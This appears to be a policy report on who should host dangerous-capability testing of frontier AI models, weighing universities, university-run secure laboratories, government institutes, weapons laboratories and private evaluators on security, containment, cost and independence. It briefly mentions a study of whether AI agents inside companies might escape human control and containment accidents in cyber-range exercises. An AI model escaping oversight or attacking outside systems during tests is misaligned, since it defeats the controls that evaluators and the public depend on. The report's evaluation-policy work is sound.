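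*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This order is awkward because the auditors will start work before anyone has settled the standards for their audits. Each company will also choose its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

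A university could probably qualify. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise by companies to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", which doesn't exclude any type of institution. But a company with a December deadline will prefer an organisation that already has a contract and a team. Few universities could provide half a dozen experienced people at a few weeks' notice and let them work inside a company for months.

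Anthropic's condition about equity could cause more trouble, because large university endowments commonly hold shares in companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, if only through index funds. A strict ban on equity would disqualify many of the richest universities from auditing those companies. A sensible rule would distinguish between a diversified fund and a direct stake in an AI company, and would require the university to keep audit results from its investment managers.

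Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would recognise outside verification bodies in federal law. A university could reasonably seek to become one, perhaps through a separate centre with its own staff and accounts, if the final eligibility rules allowed it. Because the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, such a body would presumably have to assess companies against their own policies or voluntary standards. This would be a weaker check than inspecting a factory against a legal limit, and a company could make it easier to pass by writing vaguer policies.

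### Faster and better paid, but with few customers

Private evaluators' clearest advantage over universities is speed. METR finished its Hugging Face investigation in five weeks. In that time, a university ethics committee like Zurich's might have met once. Private evaluators can also pay more. METR has advertised technical jobs at over $200,000 a year, and Irregular announced in 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors. An evaluator with that much money can keep engineers between projects, which a department funded by one-year grants cannot do.

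Good engineers have not stopped models from outgrowing the tests, however. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. It judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

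Private evaluators have fewer known security failures than universities, but they are also much smaller targets and have existed for only a few years. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. It did well to report these incidents, which it called near-misses, but a more skilled attacker might have got further.

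Commercial testing has its worst record on containment, since all four accidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) happened in Irregular's exercises. Because there are so few specialist firms, developers can't easily avoid sharing a supplier and its mistakes. METR found no sign in its first scan of its own tests that any agent had attacked outsiders.

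The shortage of customers is harder to fix than any of this. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that offends one may lose a large part of its market. METR has reduced this risk a little by working with several of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape human control. But if all four stopped cooperating, METR would lose much of its ability to do its job, while a university would still be able to teach.

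METR's record is also too short to show whether it would resist serious pressure. It became an independent organisation only in late 2023. In its reviews of Anthropic in May, October and November 2026, it criticised the company's reasoning or evidence but agreed each time that the risk was low. It may have agreed because Anthropic was right. METR would face a real test if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic, with a launch date approaching, disagreed.

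## What mixed arrangements are possible?

Several American universities run secure laboratories away from their main campuses. The staff work for the university, but many hold security clearances and most of their projects are for the Defense Department. A university could therefore host dangerous-capability testing at a guarded site.

### Three laboratories that universities already run

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs its Lincoln Laboratory for the government as a federally funded research and development centre, under a long-term agreement that limits the laboratory's other work. According to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*, about 4,500 MIT employees worked there in the 2025 financial year, and the Defense Department supplies 90% of the funding. ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation* reports that the current contract runs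 to March 2030 and that most of the work takes place at an Air Force base. Biotechnology and human systems received 7% of the funding in 2025, and cybersecurity and information sciences 6%, so the laboratory has specialists in two of the fields that dangerous-capability testers need.

Johns Hopkins University owns the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, which works mainly for the Defense Department and NASA. Johns Hopkins APL (2026) announced in April that its staff could now build a large language model from scratch, partly so that they can vet the models the government uses and evaluate those of its adversaries. People who have trained a model should be better at telling whether a low score is due to the model or to a badly run test. APL also runs an institute for trustworthy autonomous systems jointly with the university's engineering school. Johns Hopkins took part in the US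 government's AI safety consortium through that institute, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

Carnegie Mellon University has run the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in Pittsburgh since 1985. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* reports that the Defense Department renewed the arrangement without competition, in a five-year contract worth $1.5 billion. The institute has a team that responds to AI security incidents, and it helped create the Defense Department's scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* notes. That scheme checks compliance with the standard that Georgia Tech and Penn State allegedly violated in the cases they settled.

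The Defense Department clears the people and buildings at all three laboratories for secret work, and none of the laboratories depends on AI companies for its income. But there is little public evidence that any of them has tested a current frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways to Evaluate Large Language Models* describes the closest example, a 2024 paper in which SEI and OpenAI staff made 14 recommendations for testing models' hacking skills. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says SEI's AI work concentrates on defence rather than the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. The laboratories have the buildings and many of the right people, but they would have to learn part of the job from UK AISI or METR.

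### The protests around 1970

During the Vietnam War, many students and some professors wanted their universities to stop working on weapons. At MIT they objected to Lincoln Laboratory and to the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system for the Apollo spacecraft and was working on guidance for the Navy's Poseidon nuclear missile. A panel that MIT set up in 1969 recommended keeping both laboratories and shifting them towards civilian research. In November demonstrators picketed the Instrumentation Laboratory, and police in riot gear cleared them. The following May, MIT announced it would give up the laboratory, which became an independent non-profit organisation, the Draper Laboratory, in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln, which was several miles from the campus.

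In April 1969, students occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days because researchers there did classified work on electronic warfare. The university ended classified research on campus and, in 1970, separated from the Stanford Research Institute, a large contract laboratory it controlled. Many of the protesters had instead asked Stanford to keep the institute and restrict what it did.

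Neither separation stopped the military work. Draper still designs missile guidance, and the former Stanford institute, now SRI International, still takes defence contracts. The main change was that students and professors lost whatever influence they had over the projects. A university that moved its AI tests to an independent company to calm the campus would likewise lose its influence over them.

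AI testing is easier to justify than missile guidance research, since its purpose is to find out how dangerous a product is. But a test for a military sponsor may produce a working attack that the sponsor wants to keep and use. A university that hosts such tests should decide beforehand whether to allow this, and tell its staff and students its decision.

### Los Alamos under the University of California

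The University of California was the sole manager of Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1943 until 2006, when it lost that position because of a series of security failures.

In 1999 the laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. The espionage case collapsed. Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges after nine months in jail, and the judge apologised to him. But Lee had copied secret weapon codes to an unsecured network and portable tapes, and the laboratory had not noticed for years. Congress responded to the affair by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now tests Claude for nuclear knowledge. In 2000 two hard drives of nuclear weapons information went missing from a vault and were later found behind a photocopier.

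After a further scandal over purchasing, the energy secretary announced in 2003 that other organisations could compete for the contract. The most expensive failure came in July 2004, when staff could not find two classified computer disks and the director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory, some of it for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Somebody had printed barcode labels for them and entered them in the inventory. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million, and the government withheld most of the university's management fee for the year.

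In June 2006 a partnership of the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other contractors took over the management of Los Alamos. That October, police on a drugs call found classified documents in the home of a woman who had worked at the laboratory for a subcontractor. The government proposed a $3 million penalty for the university, because many of the security weaknesses dated from its time in charge.

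The University of California's record at Los Alamos is a warning, but it does not show that open campuses are unsafe, because the lab had fences, guards and cleared staff throughout. Adding private firms to the management did not solve the lab's problems. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground store and released radioactive material. The government later replaced the managing company with a non-profit partnership of the research organisation Battelle, Texas A&M and, once again, the University of California.

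The phantom disks are the most useful part of this history for an AI host. Poor records alone were enough to close a national laboratory, because nobody could prove that the secrets were safe. A host that can't list every account with access to an unrestricted model, or every copy of a hazardous test, would be in the same position after a scare. The government could also withhold the fee, impose penalties and give the work to somebody else, and AI companies and regulators should want the same powers in their own contracts with a host.

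### Who should assign the testers?

In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), the AI company Anthropic expects private firms to build tests under contract, universities to run their own testing programmes (some under government supervision), and governments to carry out a small number of tests themselves. Governments would concentrate on national security, where some of the necessary knowledge is classified.

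Anthropic also proposes testing in two stages. A fast automated stage would cover many risks and favour false alarms over missed dangers. Any model that raised an alarm would go to a slower stage led by human experts. Universities could help build and run the first stage without dangerous materials. But frontier models now do so well on biology questions that nearly all of them would need the second stage, which would leave the secure hosts with a backlog.

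Anthropic leaves open who would match a model with a tester. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose giving that job to a new international body, so that developers could not shop around for a lenient evaluator. The consortium would accredit evaluators for particular risks, assign each frontier model to several of them and set the price. Evaluators with a conflict of interest could join but might not get to vote on standards. If there were too few accredited evaluators, the consortium would find academics with the right skills to help them.

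That reserve role suits universities, because a professor could join a difficult test for a month without the university hosting it. The rest of the plan is harder to carry out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators anonymous so that developers can't punish them, but concede that this may be unrealistic in a field where people know each other. The plan's fixed prices could break competition law. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't settle how to fund the plan, though they like the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where richer countries pay more but each member has one vote. An international body would have the most trouble with the tests that matter most to governments, since no country would share its nuclear secrets with an international committee.

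A more recent proposal would use the university-run laboratories. The presidential order of June 2026 calls for a classified process to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". It asks companies to give the government 30 days with such a model before wider release, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A memo in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set the threshold and then alone decides which models exceed it. The memo would have the Defense Department assign the testing to Lincoln Laboratory, SEI or two similar centres. They would report whether a model was above the threshold, below it or undetermined, and the NSA's director would still decide.

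This arrangement would bring in testers with no stake in an AI company's success, but they would not be independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also fund the centres. The memo accepts that they are "not perfectly insulated". A centre that disagreed with the NSA would have to tell the NSA so in a classified report. Sending a copy to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence would help, without requiring anyone to publish secrets.

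The other Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a new laboratory for the Commerce Department. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while a larger one might resemble SEI, which has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. Recent centres of this kind have taken around 18 months to set up. UK AISI's ranges went from unsolved by any model to solved in less than 18 months, so using an existing laboratory seems better, at least to begin with.

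Some work is already divided more simply, with a university building a test that anyone can inspect and the government running it. NIST reports that CAISI used ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon's public hacking test, when it compared American and Chinese models after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

These proposals sort the work by institution. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes sorting the data used to train biological AI models into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name imitates the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

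| Level | Data it covers | Who could use it | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users with managed access | Logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on how animal viruses jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with a verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
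| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist vaccines and drugs | Users with approval for a particular project | A locked computing environment, decoy files |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse | Users who have passed screening in advance | All of these, with stricter identity checks |

The case for controlling data rests on a few experiments. The developers of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 left out data on certain viruses, and both models then did worse on tasks involving them. Some of the paper's authors later trained Evo 2 further on data about viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid virus would escape immunity. So withholding data can weaken a model, but someone who has the data can restore the ability.

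For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, separate systems like those that already protect medical records in health research. Scientists send their code to the data, and a person checks the results before they leave the environment. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. These environments are expensive, especially with enough computing power to train AI, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use.

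The levels would transfer to AI testing fairly well. A university could put a published question set at level 0, unpublished virology questions at level 2 and transcripts from an unfiltered model at level 3. This would be more sensible than declaring a whole laboratory open or secret. However, scientists can set a dataset's level in advance based on what they plan to measure, whereas nobody knows how dangerous a transcript will be until the model has written it. The university would have to put new results at the highest plausible level, then lower the level after somebody had read them.

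Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that their levels are partly guesswork. They assume that data on what viruses do is more dangerous than genetic sequences alone. If models learn to predict what a virus does from its sequence, the researchers would have to redraw the boundaries between levels.

Their plan for enforcing the levels deals with some of the faults of biosafety committees. An independent national board would write specific rules for private companies as well as universities, and scientists would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues think it is probably wrong to leave universities to regulate such data from start to finish. But the lead scientist would classify the data first and a local committee would usually check it, which is the same weakness as in the July 2026 policy on pathogen research. The board's more precise rules should help, but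 the board would also need to audit some of the projects that scientists had put at level 0.

AI companies could apply the same idea to their models. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that a company unlock sensitive subjects one at a time, for users who have proved their identity or hold a biosafety certificate. A university virology team would get a model that answered questions about viruses but still refused to hack, so a stolen password would do less damage. Nobody has shown that the method can separate subjects reliably, and testers who need to find the limits of a model's abilities would still want everything unlocked.

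### Four tests and five hosts

The scores below illustrate how far the seven criteria can settle the choice of host. They are judgements about a good example of each type of institution in late 2026. For security, containment and legal authority, a score of 1 is enough for public material, 2 for a frontier model without its safeguards, and 3 for state secrets or something equally dangerous. For the other criteria, 1 is weak, 2 is fair and 3 is strong.

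| Criterion | University department | University-run secure laboratory | Government AI institute | Nuclear weapons laboratory | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Access and computing power | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Security | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Containment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Legal authority | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Independence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
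| Freedom to publish | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 13 |

Every host gets the same score for independence because departments and private evaluators need the goodwill of AI companies, and the other hosts answer to a government. A host's independence depends more on its contracts than on its type.

The totals are a poor guide because following them would mean giving every test to a government institute, including the nuclear test, which it lacks the legal authority to run, and a public question set, which would waste its time. A serious weakness in security or containment should rule a host out, so it makes more sense to set a minimum for each test and then choose among the hosts that meet it.

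| Test | Minimum security | Minimum containment | Minimum legal authority | Hosts that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public biology question set, with a released model | 1 | 1 | 1 | All five |
| Uplift study in a teaching laboratory, with biology filters off | 2 | 1 | 1 | All except the university department |
| Hard cyber range, with safeguards off | 2 | 2 | 1 | Secure laboratory, government institute, weapons laboratory |
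| Nuclear weapons knowledge | 3 | 2 | 3 | Weapons laboratory |

The first and last rows are easy to place. The questions in the public set are already on the internet and anybody can use the model, so a university department can run the test cheaply and publish everything. The nuclear test has to go to a weapons laboratory because the law restricts who may know the answers. Lincoln Laboratory's clearances would not be enough, since the test also needs people who know how real weapons work.

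Where to house the uplift study is less clear. A department falls one point short on security, but it has the teaching laboratory and a supply of beginners, which most qualifying hosts lack. Raising a department's security to 2 is probably easier than building a teaching laboratory somewhere else.

The researchers can also change the minimum security level by redesigning the study. If participants used an ordinary released model for a harmless task, level 1 would be enough and the department would qualify as it is. If the task taught them a step that was useful mainly for making a weapon, level 2 would be too low. A university should therefore settle the design before it decides where to run the study.

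Where to house the cyber range depends on two judgements. The first is whether the test could uncover unpublished flaws in software that people use. Zero Energy led models to do original security research. If a test is likely to uncover such flaws, the minimum for security should be 3. The two kinds of laboratory would then qualify, but a government institute would qualify only if it ran the test at a more secure site.

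The second judgement is whether any host deserves a 2 for containment. UK AISI gets a 2 because it rebuilt its controls after the July 2026 accident, but the new controls have been in use for only a few months. The secure laboratories get a 2 for their experience with isolated networks, but they have no public record of containing a frontier model. Private evaluators get a 1 because of the four accidents in Irregular's exercises, though METR might deserve better because it found no such attacks when it first scanned its own tests. If these tests need a 3, no host should run them yet.

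A secure laboratory could raise its score by holding its own copy of the weights and testing the model on a network with no outside connection. In a partial precedent, OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientific and national security research. But the host would then have to protect the weights. Only a few places could do that, possibly including Lincoln Laboratory but not a campus department.

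### What a university would need for the two middle tests

For the uplift study, the university would need a controlled room, named accounts for the model and a trusted research environment for the transcripts. A panel from outside the research group would have to approve the plan before anyone got access, and the biosafety committee and ethics board would carry out their usual reviews. Many universities with a medical school already have a suitable computing environment, so the extra cost would mostly be staff. SEI's budget is about $186,000 per employee, so two people to manage access and check what leaves the system would cost about $370,000 a year, which is modest compared with the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's trial.

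The cyber range would need a separate laboratory with permanent staff. The university would have to isolate the test machines, pay outsiders to inspect them before the first test, and keep an exact inventory of accounts, tools and results. It would also need insurance and someone on duty at all hours to stop a run. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At SEI's average per employee, they would cost about $930,000 a year. Ten more people to build ranges and run tests would bring the total to about $2.8 million a year, before buildings and computing.

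That figure is probably low, because SEI's average includes administrative staff and the best testers could earn far more at an AI company. The Federation of American Scientists memo on the presidential order estimates that its plan would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards, for 38 to 58 full-time technical staff and an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At the later budget, each evaluation would cost about $0.7–3.3 million. The memo calls its staffing numbers hypothetical, and nobody outside the Defense Department can check them. Still, a university team that cost $2.8 million a year and ran two or three hard tests in that time would fall within that range per test.

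Few research grants would pay for a university laboratory that tests AI for dangerous capabilities. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports that AI Forge, a programme two US research agencies announced with CAISI in 2026, offers universities one-year projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The largest of these could cover the staff for about a year. Several universities could share one laboratory, much as Bloomfield and colleagues want small biology groups to share a computing environment. With six partners, each would pay less than $500,000 a year towards the staff.

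The uplift study could stay nearly as open as other research on people. Students and foreign researchers could work on it. The team could publish its design, success rates and mistakes, and withhold only the transcripts and any method that proved dangerous. The contract with the AI company would have to allow this.

The cyber laboratory would be much less open. MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* warns that only US citizens and other authorised people can take part in research there, which can exclude students and postdoctoral researchers, and that there can be limits on publication. A new laboratory would not need to copy all of these rules if its tests were unclassified, but it would still have to vet its staff, control visitors and withhold some results, so doctoral students might be unable to publish part of their thesis. To avoid this, a university could staff the laboratory with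 permanent employees and let students work on public versions of the tests, built from flaws that developers have already repaired.
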